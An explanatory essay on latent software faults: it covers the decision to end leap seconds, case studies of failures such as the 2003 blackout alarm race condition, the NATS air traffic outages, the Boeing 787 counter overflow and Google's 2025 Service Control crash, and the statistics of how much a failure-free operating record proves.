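Timekeepers had already decided to end leap seconds, mostly because of the positive ones. BIPM's *Resolution 4 of the 27th CGPM (2022)* committed them to raising the permitted gap between UT1 and UTC "in, or before, 2035" and requested a proposal for the new limit. The prospect of a negative leap second then made waiting until 2035 look riskier than acting sooner. According to the minutes in BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, most member states' representatives wanted the change "as fast as possible".

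On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, meeting in Versailles, voted to make the change eight years sooner. *Мировое время отвяжут от вращения Земли с 20 мая 2027 года* (Петров, 2026) quotes the adopted text, which makes continuous UTC effective on 20 May 2027 and sets the maximum difference from UT1 at 3,600 seconds, or one hour. The text says this will keep UTC continuous for several centuries. The resolution also cites the 30% chance of a negative leap second before 2035 and notes that most critical infrastructure is unprepared for one, Mediasat reports. The president of the conference's committee on time called the decision especially timely for the same reason, 罗 (2026) writes in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*. The only usual leap second date left before the change is 31 December 2026.

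The vote was by majority. Britain, which has a historical tie to Greenwich Mean Time, was among the proposal's opponents, although Shemar, at the country's own measurement laboratory, argued that the change would reduce risks to computers and infrastructure. Some astronomers and others also think that civil time should follow the Earth's rotation. That objection is weaker for daily life, because the effect is small compared with existing differences between clock time and solar time. In many countries, time zones already put clock time more than an hour away from solar time, and daylight saving shifts it by an hour twice a year.

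Russia's objection was technical. Its satellite navigation system, GLONASS, incorporates leap seconds, whereas GPS time leaves them out. Russia voted against the 2022 resolution and wanted to wait until 2040 or later, Scientific American reported at the time. The objection is serious because Russia would have to change a working system in space, and the new timetable leaves it seven months. But no system has had to process a leap second since the end of 2016, so for most purposes continuous UTC prolongs the conditions in which every system, including GLONASS, has run for nearly ten years. The operating record is unusually relevant here because those conditions would change so little.

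The difference between UT1 and UTC has stayed within 0.9 seconds since 1972 but will go beyond that limit, and some software and equipment may depend on the limit without anyone having written it down. One known case is the code that certain radio stations use to broadcast the difference, which only covers values from −0.9 to 0.9 seconds. Some of these stations will stop sending the value when it passes one second, while others are updating their code. A world radio conference has set a 2040 deadline for the updates. According to BIPM's minutes, satellite navigation systems will not need an update for many decades.

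A gap of a full hour is much further off. At the average rate from 1972 to 2016, it would take 6,000 years to build up, though the Earth's long-term slowing will shorten that. Press estimates range from more than 1,000 years to around 3,000. The conference has not settled how anyone would insert a leap hour.

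## Failures set off by rare timing, unusual inputs or long running times

Engineers know when to watch for trouble from leap seconds and leap days, but many other triggers have no set date. A fault may appear only when two events fall within the same millisecond, when a system receives an odd but valid flight plan, or when a machine has been on for most of a year. Ordinary use can produce all of these conditions, so a long operating record ought to be stronger evidence against such faults than against a year 2038 failure. How much stronger depends on how often those conditions occurred during that time, which the system's operators usually didn't know.

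### The alarm program in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Ontario, cutting off power to about 50 million people. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy ran its control room on General Electric's XA/21 system. At 2:14 p.m. the XA/21 program that alerts operators to grid faults stalled, and nothing on their screens showed that it had.

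According to the joint US and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout, unprocessed data piled up and the main server failed at 2:41. XA/21 moved its programs, including the stalled one, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. At 3:08 technicians finished restarting the main server and saw all its programs running. The alarm program was still frozen, but the technicians did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. The operators did not realize until about 3:42 that they had lost their alarms, and by 4:13 the blackout was almost complete. The task force also blamed overgrown trees and poor monitoring, but the stall deprived the operators of time in which they could have cut demand to protect the rest of the grid.

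The fault was a race condition, a mistake in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Suppose two processes are each adding an alarm to a list of ten. Both read that the list has ten entries. One writes its alarm in position 11 and sets the total to 11. The other, using the old total, writes its alarm over the first one and also sets the total to 11. The first alarm is lost, and neither process detects an error. Programmers prevent this with a lock that makes the second process wait. Mike Unum of GE told the website SecurityFocus in 2004 that a coding error had let two processes write to the same data at once. The damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds.

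Unum also said that XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without anything setting off the bug. That is about 342 years, so he must have been adding up many sites. He doubted that more testing would have found the bug. He was probably right about the usual kind of testing, but GE's own engineers reproduced the failure about eight weeks after the blackout by adding deliberate delays to the code while feeding it alarms. A delay that stretches a window from one millisecond to one second makes a random event a thousand times as likely to fall inside it. The engineers could have used this technique before the blackout, but they would have had to add delays in a great many places.

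The three million hours may also have included failures that nobody reported. If the alarm program had frozen at another utility on a quiet day, the staff might have just restarted the server.

### One millisecond on 8 September 2026

NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, had the same kind of failure 23 years later. Its National Airspace System (NAS) stores flight plans and allocates the codes that identify aircraft on radar. In a preliminary report published eight days after the failure, NATS (2026) blamed it on a "legacy and previously unknown software defect" and several specific events that happened at the same time.

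The NAS was processing a manual request for an aircraft code. The request was valid, according to TechRadar's *'Unknown defect' grounded 2,000 UK flights in travel chaos*. The NAS paused it to deal with something more urgent, which NATS has not described. It then resumed the request incorrectly and produced a corrupted result, which damaged some later updates to flight data. According to the report, as quoted by Cyprus Mail, the update would have finished normally if the urgent request had arrived "even one millisecond earlier or later".

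Computers often pause one task to run a more urgent one. This is safe as long as the paused task's data is unchanged when it resumes. A common mistake is to store a half-finished result in a place that the urgent task also uses, so the first task resumes with the wrong data. That would fit the description, but NATS has not said whether it happened.

The first error did not stop any flights. Formosa Deportiva's *Flight chaos for hundreds of thousands was caused in millisecond* places the corruption at 10:00. At 10:02 engineers learned that the link between the NAS and London Area Control, which handles high-altitude traffic over England and Wales, had dropped. At 10:06 they reported that it had recovered with no effect on operations, though they kept investigating. The link dropped again at 12:32. Corrupted data left over from the morning is a much more likely cause than a second millisecond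 coincidence on the same day, so the NAS had probably contained errors for two and a half hours while it appeared to work.

NATS designed the link to drop as a safeguard when one side detects a serious error in the data, so that the error stays local. Controllers could still see aircraft on radar and speak to their pilots, but they had to transfer flights to neighbouring centres manually. That takes longer, so NATS let in fewer aircraft. It restarted the NAS between 2:50 and 4:09 p.m. and returned to full operations at 7:30.

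Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* reports that a major incident was declared after 1:32 p.m. That time seems too late, because NATS's chief executive had told government officials at 1:25 that one was under way.

NATS had expected about 8,000 flights that day and handled 6,094. It says more than 2,000 flights were delayed, cancelled or diverted. ABC News' *UK air traffic controller blames a millisecond-software glitch for flight cancellations* (2026) and other outlets reported this as 2,000 cancellations. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the cost of computer incidents, estimated the cost at about £33 million, based on 1,152 cancellations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Centre estimated that 450,000 passengers had flights cancelled or delayed by more than two hours.

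How long had the NAS run with this fault? NATS has not given the defect's age, although it handles more than 2.5 million flights in a typical year. Some invented numbers show how a window of a millisecond can stay unvisited for decades. Suppose staff request 100 codes by hand each day and 100 urgent tasks of the harmful kind arrive each day, all at random times. A day contains 86.4 million milliseconds, so the expected number of collisions per day is

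100 × 100 ÷ 86,400,000,

or one in 8,640 days, nearly 24 years. If both kinds of request become twice as common, the rate quadruples, and the expected wait falls to about six years. A clean record from quieter years would therefore make the busier system look safer than it is. The requests would not really be random either. They would bunch together in busy hours, which makes collisions more likely.

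Harding (2026), in *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos*, describes the millisecond as an exposure window. Testers who repeated the code request at random moments could have missed the defect for years. They would have needed a test that interrupts the request at a chosen point, lets it resume and checks the result, then repeats this at the next point. With 10,000 points and one second per test, testing each type of interruption would take under three hours. This is easier for a small piece of code than for a whole air traffic system, and someone has to decide which pieces to test this way.

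By the time of the preliminary report, NATS's supplier had delivered a permanent fix, which still had to pass safety checks. Engineers who knew where to look had found and repaired the mistake in about a week, so the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, reasonably asked why nobody had discovered it before it caused chaos. NATS promised a full report on the root causes within 60 days. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), is conducting its own review, with an initial report due by the end of January 2027 and a final one by 8 March, according to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026).

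### Two places called DVL

NATS stressed that the 2026 failure was unrelated to the one on 28 August 2023. The 2023 failure began in a different program, FPRSA-R, which receives flight plans and prepares them for the rest of the system. NATS (2023) reported that FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans over five years.

The plan that stopped it was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Flight plans name the points on a route with short codes, and the codes are not unique. On this route DVL meant both Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in Normandy. NATS (2023) had a preliminary report ready within a week. The failure took these steps:

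1. FPRSA-R held two versions of the plan, the airline's own, which listed only some points, and an expanded one, which listed every point along the route. It had to cut out the British part for controllers.
2. In the expanded version it found the points where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It then looked for the same two points in the airline's version and found the entry point.
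3. The exit point was missing from the airline's version. This was normal, because airlines don't have to list it, so the program tried the next point after the exit. That was missing too.
4. It tried the point after that, which was Deauville, DVL. The airline's version did contain a DVL, but it was Devils Lake, thousands of miles before the entry point.
5. The British part of the flight now ended before it began. The program could not make sense of this and shut itself down.

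The backup then took over, received the same flight plan and also shut down, according to Air Freight News. All of this took less than 20 seconds. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, and NATS restricted traffic while engineers looked for the cause.

NATS's chief executive, Martin Rolfe, said the company had never seen these circumstances before, and NATS called the event "one in 15 million", according to Cyprus Mail. That figure is the number of plans before the first failure. It doesn't measure how likely the next plan was to cause one, because flight plans are not random draws. Airlines fly the same routes repeatedly, and if this airline had filed an identical plan the next day, FPRSA-R would have stopped again. A new route or airline can raise the chance of such a plan overnight.

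International bodies had been trying for years to reduce the number of duplicate names, so NATS could have tested the program with plans that contained them. Those tests might still have missed this failure, since it also required the exit point and the one after it to be missing. A simpler test would have been to feed in any plan that broke the program's assumptions. That could have revealed that one plan the program could not understand would shut down both copies for everybody. If the program had set the bad plan aside for a person to check and continued with the others, the failure would have been a minor nuisance.

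The review panel estimated that the failure of NATS's flight planning system cost between £75 million and £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines (International Airport Review, *AirportsUK has responded to NATS report on its flight planning system failure*). The panel made 34 recommendations (CAA, 2025). Haigh (2024), then transport secretary, told Parliament that the panel thought the same circumstances were unlikely to recur, and that the outcome would be different if they did.

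This was probably correct, but it concerned one fault. In June 2026 the CAA closed the last two recommendations (CAA, 2026). One asked NATS to keep as much airspace open as possible during a major disruption, and the regulator was satisfied with NATS's evidence that it could. Less than three months later the NAS failed, and restrictions lasted about six hours. On 21 September a network fault at NATS's other main centre, in Prestwick, probably led to the cancellation of 117 departures. NATS said that this was unrelated too. That may well be true each time, and it is some reassurance about the fault just repaired. But a run of unrelated failures suggests that more faults remain in the system than one recurring fault would.

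### The aircraft that should not stay on for 248 days

In the spring of 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of their Boeing 787s at regular intervals. Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, causing each unit to enter a protective mode and stop its generator from supplying power. The engines drive four main generators. If all four of their control units were powered up together, the aircraft would lose all four generators at once, even in flight, in a common-cause failure. The aircraft has an emergency turbine that drops into the airstream and supplies some power, but the FAA warned that pilots could lose control of the aircraft.

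The FAA did not give the size of the counter, but the number of days suggests it. A signed 32-bit counter that adds one every hundredth of a second overflows after 2³¹ steps, and there are 100 × 86,400 = 8,640,000 hundredths of a second in a day, so it lasts

2,147,483,648 ÷ 8,640,000 = 248.55 days,

or 248 days, 13 hours and 14 minutes. The same counter lasts 68 years if it counts seconds, as Unix does.

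By then airlines had been flying 787s for three and a half years, and Boeing had delivered more than 200 of them. None had lost power in this way. Boeing said its records showed that airlines had switched every aircraft off and on again during maintenance, so probably none had come near the limit in hundreds of aircraft-years of service.

The order required a shutdown at least every 120 days. An airline that missed one deadline and met the next would reach 240 days, eight days short of the limit. Boeing was preparing a repair to the code, which is stronger than a repair that depends on people remembering to switch something off. In 2020 the FAA ordered 787 operators to restart their aircraft at least every 51 days because a separate fault could stop the onboard network from rejecting out-of-date information.

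Testers can reach the 248-day state in 6.5 seconds by starting the counter at 2,147,483,000, which is 648 steps before it overflows. Linux builds in a similar test by starting the kernel's 32-bit tick counter at a value that overflows five minutes after the computer starts, so that software which mishandles the overflow fails during development rather than after months in service. Each restart therefore adds another overflow to the operating record.

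### Code that a staged release never ran

Large internet companies usually release new software one region at a time, watching for trouble before moving on to the next. Google did this on 29 May 2025 with a new feature in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's limits. The new code added extra checks on those limits, but it ran only for a type of policy that nobody had yet created. The release caused no problems in any region.

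On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, Google added a policy of the new type with some fields accidentally left blank. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. In every region, the new code looked up a value that was not there, had no instructions for that case, and crashed. When Service Control restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. Spotify, Discord and many other services had trouble, as did part of Cloudflare, which relied on Google for some of its storage.

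Google's incident report says engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the new code within 40. Recovery took longer in the largest regions, where all the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database that held the policies. One region in the central United States took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

The code had run for 14 days without failing, in every region and on an enormous number of requests, but none of those requests had run the part that failed. A staged release is meant to expose a fault in one place first. Google staged the release of the code but not of the policy that activated it. Google said that a switch enabling the feature gradually, region by region, would have caught the problem in its test environment. That seems likely only if the test policies also had blank fields. Even with well-formed test policies,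 the switch might have limited the damage, because the faulty policy would have reached active code in fewer places.

In November 2026 a much slower release in the United States ended in a worse disruption. The contractor L3Harris was replacing the FAA's old copper communications lines with optical fibre and would eventually convert more than 3,600 routers. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that it had installed 400 upgraded routers, 69 of which were operating. On 13 November a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, retried an installation that he had failed to complete in October. According to the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, the technician did not know that the fibre line had a fault. He forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread over a backup copper line to control centres around the country.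 The FAA stopped departures nationwide for four hours, and airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights, according to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas*.

The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that the chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new equipment, said it had worked as L3Harris configured it, with a feature switched on that this use did not need. Each account blames someone else, but they may all be partly true, since a flood could need the faulty line, the configuration and the mixture of old and new equipment at once. L3Harris said the failure happened "despite years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification". If Bedford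 is right, those tests would have had to include a half-working line to trigger it. The 69 routers already in operation presumably had working lines, so their record was little guide to what would happen on a bad one.

### Hours, flights and exposures

| System | Trigger | Record before the failure | Exposures in that record | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XA/21 alarms, 2003 | Two processes write to the same data within milliseconds | Over 3 million hours, by GE's count | None known | No alarms for almost an hour and a half before a blackout affecting 50 million people |
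| FPRSA-R, 2023 | Plan with a duplicate name, and without the exit point and the next point | Over 15 million flight plans in five years | None known | Both copies shut down; cost of £75–100 million |
| NAS, 2026 | Urgent task interrupts a code request within about a millisecond | Unpublished; over 2.5 million flights in a typical year | None known | Over 2,000 flights delayed, cancelled or diverted |
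| Boeing 787 generators | 248.55 days of continuous power | Three and a half years, over 200 aircraft | Probably none in service | None in flight; Boeing found the fault in a laboratory |
| Google Service Control, 2025 | Policy of a new type with blank fields | 14 days in every region | None | Worldwide errors, for up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region |
| FAA network, 2026 | New router on a faulty line (cause disputed) | 69 upgraded routers operating | None known | Four-hour halt; over 16,000 flights cancelled |

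The companies measured their records in hours, flight plans, years or days because those are easy to count. Predicting these failures depends on the fourth column, which is empty or nearly so, partly because of how such faults work. When the trigger causes the failure almost every time, the first exposure is usually also the first known failure, so the earlier record usually contains no exposures. Three million hours are then evidence of how rare the trigger is at the sites where the software ran, but not of what the software does when the trigger occurs. Even where engineers can count exposures without a failure, the count only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

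The Cyber Monitoring Centre warned that the risk from undiscovered defects is higher while NATS relies on old systems. Age is a poor guide to risk in these cases, since FPRSA-R was a five-year-old replacement and Google's code was two weeks old. Old code has had more time to run under the conditions that trigger its defects, but fewer people may understand it, and the conditions around it may have changed since its engineers last tested it. Eastern Eye's *How a software glitch lasting milliseconds ground thousands of flights?* says that NATS plans to propose another £1 billion of investment up to 2033. Any new systems this pays for will start with no operating record.

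Engineers can count some exposures automatically with tools that record how many times each line of a program has run. On 11 June 2025, such a count would have shown zero for the lines that crashed Google's service the next day. The same tools would have been little help to GE or NATS, because the lines that failed in XA/21 and the NAS had presumably run many thousands of times, and only their order in time was new. The steps of two processes can interleave in 184,756 ways if each process has ten steps, and in about 138 billion ways if each has 20. Testers therefore have to choose which orders to try, and they usually choose by looking for the places where two processes share data.

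## How often faults hide: statistics from large samples of software

Investigators write case reports about systems that failed, so the reports are a biased sample. Suppose 10,000 systems each run for ten years without trouble, and then five of them fail badly. Each of the five reports will mention the ten clean years, as NATS mentioned its 15 million flight plans. But the other 9,995 systems had ten clean years too. The five reports prove that a system with a clean record can fail, but not how often that happens or how much a clean record lowers the risk. To estimate those, we need data on many faults and many systems, including the ones that never made the news.

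### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of faults in the company's mainframe software. He wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them. He treated each fault as appearing at random while a machine runs, at its own average rate. Estimating that rate requires a count of failures and the total running time, but few organisations record running time. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, explains that IBM had these records because it charged customers by machine usage. Jones calls Adams's data set tiny, but says it is still one of the few public ones that include usage.

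The rates varied enormously. About a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Nobody watched a machine for 5,000 years, of course. Such estimates come from adding up the running time of many machines, and the same arithmetic gives the number of times a fault should appear in a group of them:

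machines × years ÷ mean time to failure = 1,000 × 5 ÷ 5,000 = 1

A fault with a mean time to failure of 5,000 years appears about once every five years across 1,000 machines. On any one machine it has a 0.2% chance of appearing in ten years, so about 998 of the 1,000 owners would have a ten-year record with no sign of it.

Software usually contains many faults, though. With 300 faults this rare, each owner would have about a 45% chance of encountering at least one in ten years, and the 1,000 machines would have about 60 failures a year in total. Most failures in the first year would come from faults that nobody had seen before. Removing one fault would cut the yearly total only from 60 to 59.8.

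One fault that appears every five years on each machine causes as many failures as 1,000 faults that each appear every 5,000 years. So Adams found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of high-rate faults, which customers encountered early. For most faults found later, he thought the typical customer should wait until the fault caused a failure before installing the fix, because installation takes work and the fix may contain new faults. Telstra gave a similar reason for not updating its GPS card, and the Year 2000 sceptics' "fix on failure" was much the same policy. Waiting makes sense when faults appear at random, one machine at a time, but not when a date triggers the fault on every affected machine at once.

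Littlewood and Strigini use Adams's result to explain why testing gives diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them first. Each remaining fault is harder to find and matters less. In the testing of one command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

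Adams could count only faults that some customer had encountered. If IBM's customers had run a product for 50,000 machine-years, a 5,000-year fault would have appeared about ten times, but a fault with a mean time of 5 million years would have had only a 1% chance of appearing. The code could have contained any number of such faults, so the true share of very rare faults was probably more than a third. Unreported failures also make a fault look rarer than it is. The rates are also averages over customers. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, so a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on average could appear every month at a site with an unusual workload.

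### How many conditions have to combine

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to coincide to cause real software failures. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two. The count matters because testers would have little hope of finding failures in advance if they needed dozens of conditions. The study analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system under development and compared them with earlier studies of other software. In recalled medical devices, 97% of the faults needed at most two conditions and none needed more than four. In the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% needed one or two, and none needed more than six.

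These small numbers make testing far more practical. A device with 20 settings, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations, which would take more than three trillion years to test at one per second. But there are only 4,845 ways to choose four settings out of 20, and each choice has 10,000 combinations of values. One test fixes all 20 settings, so it covers one combination for each of the 4,845 choices. A perfectly efficient plan would need 10,000 tests, and a realistic one about 20,000, which would take less than six hours at the same speed. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, where Kuhn worked, calls this approach "effectively exhaustive", with the qualification "within reason!"

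Testing only pairs of settings takes less work but is less dependable. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which such testing could have found between 50% and 97% of faults.

Several failures in the case reports fit the pattern. The NATS failure of 2023 required three conditions (a duplicate name, no exit point and no point after it), and the program ran for five years before they occurred together. Testers can reach a failure that depends on few conditions, but ordinary use may not reach it soon. Kuhn and colleagues give the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of a failure with one condition. Ariane 5 flew with a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor, Ariane 4, and its software failed to convert a number. More flights of Ariane 4 would not have met that condition.

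The 2038 failure also has a count of one, but testing every value of a 32-bit clock would take more than four billion tests. Testers instead sort values into groups they expect to behave alike and try one value from each. A tester who puts all dates after 2000 in one group and picks a day in 2026 will miss the fault. The method also works less well for failures that depend on the order or timing of events, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge, so it would probably have missed the one-millisecond fault at NATS in 2026.

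The medical figures come from only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other reports did not contain enough detail to count the conditions. If manufacturers wrote less about failures they could not fully explain, the missing cases could include the more complicated ones. For the browser and server, by contrast, some of the higher counts may be too high, because the researchers counted a condition when a report did not make clear whether it was necessary. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the evidence from six studies "certainly not conclusive". One of the six used errors that researchers had planted.

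Kuhn and colleagues found no clear sign that the faults left after testing are the strange ones, as people often assume. The medical devices were already in use and the NASA system was not, yet failures in the devices generally took fewer conditions to trigger. Some faults in products on the market are simple ones that nobody tried to trigger.

### Mistakes in the code that handles errors

Much of a program runs only when something has gone wrong, such as a lost connection or an unreadable file. Ordinary use rarely reaches this code, so even a long operating record may include few occasions when its faults could appear. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. They picked the failures at random from those that developers had rated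 as serious. In 48 cases, all or most users lost service or data.

In 92% of those 48 catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the less severe failures. In 35% of the catastrophic cases the mistake was trivial. The error-handling code did nothing or only wrote a log message, shut down the whole system unnecessarily, or contained a note from the programmer to finish it later. One unfinished handler brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23% of the catastrophic cases, any test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the mistake.

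This closely matches the failures of Google's Service Control and NATS's flight-plan program, which both stopped completely when they received input they could not handle. But 92% may be high partly because of the systems that Yuan and colleagues chose. Those systems are built to keep running when individual machines fail, so most of the failures that still affect everybody are likely to involve a recovery that went wrong. An earlier study of IBM's MVS operating system found that faulty recovery caused 21% of all failures between 1986 and 1989, and 36% of those with high impact. The sample of catastrophic failures is also small, with 48 cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. Of those cases, 21 came from a single system, the database HBase.

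Most of the failures took more than one event to trigger, but 90% took no more than three. The order of events usually mattered. More than half required starting a service, and a restart also exposed the fault in Telstra's GPS card. About 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time, but testers could reproduce many of these quickly. HBase, for example, normally splits a table in two only after it grows past a certain size, but a tester can trigger the split at any time.

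74% of the failures would happen every time the right sequence of events occurred. The other 26% depended on timing, and Yuan and colleagues had to add delays to the code to trigger the hardest of those they reproduced, as GE's engineers did after the 2003 blackout. Timing-dependent failures were less common in this sample than the case reports suggest.

The sample leaves out failures that nobody reported, and silent mistakes are the easiest to miss. Only one of the 48 catastrophic failures consisted of wrong results, although the hospital system that miscalculated pregnant women's ages shows how harmful those can be. The sample also omits every error that a handler dealt with correctly, as Yuan and colleagues note, so their 92% doesn't measure how often error handling fails.

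Aspirator, a program that searches code for three trivial mistakes in error handling, was run on nine systems. It examined 36,745 error handlers and found 121 definite bugs, or about one per 300 handlers. It also flagged 379 questionable cases and raised 115 false alarms. This count is a better measure of latent faults than a list of incidents because it includes faults that haven't yet caused a failure, although it covers only three kinds of mistake.

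One of the bugs was a small version of the 2038 problem. HBase created a time range by adding 1 to a timestamp to get the end of the range. If the timestamp was already the largest number that fitted, adding 1 would overflow and put the end of the range before its start. The developers had left the handler for this error empty, with the comment "Will never happen", so the program would ignore the error, which could lose data. They fixed the bug after Yuan and colleagues reported it.

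### Latent faults that never matter

A list of bugs usually records when somebody found each fault, which can be long after a programmer introduced it. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) traces known faults through earlier versions of 16 Java and Python projects. Many of the faults had been in the code for a long time, and most versions contained several at once. The counts for each version are minimums, since they leave out faults that nobody has found.

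If most software contains latent faults, finding one in a particular system is not surprising or, by itself, alarming. Some faults disappear when developers replace the code around them, and others remain but are never triggered. Suppose a product runs on 100 machines for ten years and is then retired. A fault that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of running on one machine has an 82% chance of never appearing on any of them. On a million machines, the same fault would appear about 200 times a year. Whether a fault matters depends on how rare its trigger is, how many machines share it, and how much harm each failure does.

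None of these studies followed a random sample of systems for years and compared the faults in those that failed with the faults in those that never did. Such a study would show directly how well a clean record predicts that a system will keep running without failure. It would be expensive, because someone would have to search for hidden faults in software that had not failed.

### Date and time faults in Python programs

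In *It's About Time*, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) studied 151 date and time bugs and their fixes in open-source Python programs. They described it as the first systematic study of such bugs in real software. Time zones were the largest source of mistakes. Most of the bugs involved creating a date or time value incorrectly, often because the programmer had misunderstood a library's default behavior.

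Python's date library makes one such mistake easy. One function returns the current time in UTC without labelling it as UTC, and another treats any unlabelled time as local. Passing the first function's result to the second gives the right answer on a machine set to UTC, as many servers are. On a machine set to New York time, the answer is five hours ahead in winter. The fault stays latent until the program runs on a machine set to another time zone.

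Most of the 151 bugs lay within a single function and took only a few simple lines to fix. Date faults in the case reports were often just as small. Cloudflare fixed its leap-second bug by changing one character, and Azure's leap-day failure came from code that added 1 to the year. The small size of these bugs suggests that automated tools could find the common kinds before anything triggers them, as Tiwari and colleagues propose.

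The study's ranking of causes is weaker evidence of how common rollover faults are. A time-zone fault can appear whenever someone runs the program in the wrong zone, so users find it quickly, but a 2038 fault may have no chance to appear for decades. Even if programmers made both mistakes equally often, a collection of bugs already found and fixed would contain far more time-zone faults. Python is also an unlikely place to find rollovers, because its whole numbers grow as needed. A sample of the C programs inside industrial equipment might look very different.

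*Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (2026) studies faults that appear when a Python program loads another piece of code. It covers 1,429 bugs from project histories, most of them triggered by ordinary start-up. Programs start constantly, so people would soon notice these bugs. The paper also covers 69 cases from public security advisories and finds that less common triggers could have serious security effects. The bugs people meet often are therefore not a reliable guide to the ones that do the most harm.

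Failure rates measured before a date also do not carry over to the time after it. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin made this point in the email discussion that Jones joined, and he proposed testing systems on both sides of known dates. But a system may depend on GPS time through a library without its owner knowing, and Ladkin suggested jamming the signal to find such dependencies. Disconnecting the antenna at Telstra's Melbourne site in early 2026 would have had much the same effect, and would probably have shown that the server was using a card that managers believed to be idle.

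## What a failure-free record can and cannot prove

A clean record can show that a system's failure rate is probably below some limit, but not that it is zero. Calculating that limit requires assumptions that a date, a new kind of use or a software update can make false.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every use, regardless of what happened on other uses. The chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, and lower when p is higher. So after n uses without a failure, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand clean uses give a limit of 3 in 1,000, and lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many uses.

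The flight-plan program that failed at NATS in 2023 had already processed more than 15 million plans without failing, so the upper limit on its failure rate was 3 ÷ 15,000,000, or one failure in 5 million plans. At that rate, and with about 3 million plans a year, it would fail every 20 months on average and have a 45% chance of failing in the next year. If the rate were one in 15 million, which is closer to what happened, the program would have had a 37% chance of processing its first 15 million plans without a failure. At either rate, the clean record was compatible with the failure that followed.

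Three million hours without a failure put the upper limit on the XA/21 alarm software's failure rate at one per million hours, or one every 114 years. At that rate, a single control room would rarely lose its alarms, but if 100 utilities had been running the software, the alarms would have frozen at one of them about every 14 months. The record could not rule out a rate that high, even if every earlier failure had been reported.

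The independence assumption fails most easily, and it did not hold for the flight plans because airlines repeat their routes. If the 15 million plans had covered only 50,000 different routes, NATS would have had closer to 50,000 trials, and the limit for a plan on a new route would have been about one in 17,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Their example was the protection system of a nuclear power plant, which they assessed with different degrees of doubt about independence.

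### A trigger that has not arrived

For a date fault, the formula goes wrong in a different way. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a device will fail on 19 January 2038. A million copies of it then run for a year without a clock failure. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares how likely that evidence was with the fault and without it. Before the date, a device with the fault keeps time as well as one without it, so both likelihoods are 1:

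0.1 × 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

The probability is still 10% after a million device-years. Other faults might have caused failures during that time, but they are equally likely in both cases, so they don't change the probability.

Now suppose the engineer sets one device's clock forward past the date, in a test that catches 90% of such faults, and nothing goes wrong. A device with the fault had only a 10% chance of passing, so the calculation becomes

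0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.91,

or about 1.1%. Running the same test again would add almost nothing, because it would miss the same faults. A different test might catch some of them, such as entering a date after 2038 while the clock shows today's date.

The result depends on the starting probability, which has to come from knowledge of similar devices. The British audits of 1998 found that 25% of personal computers could not handle the year 2000. Starting from 25%, the same clean test leaves a 3.2% probability of a fault.

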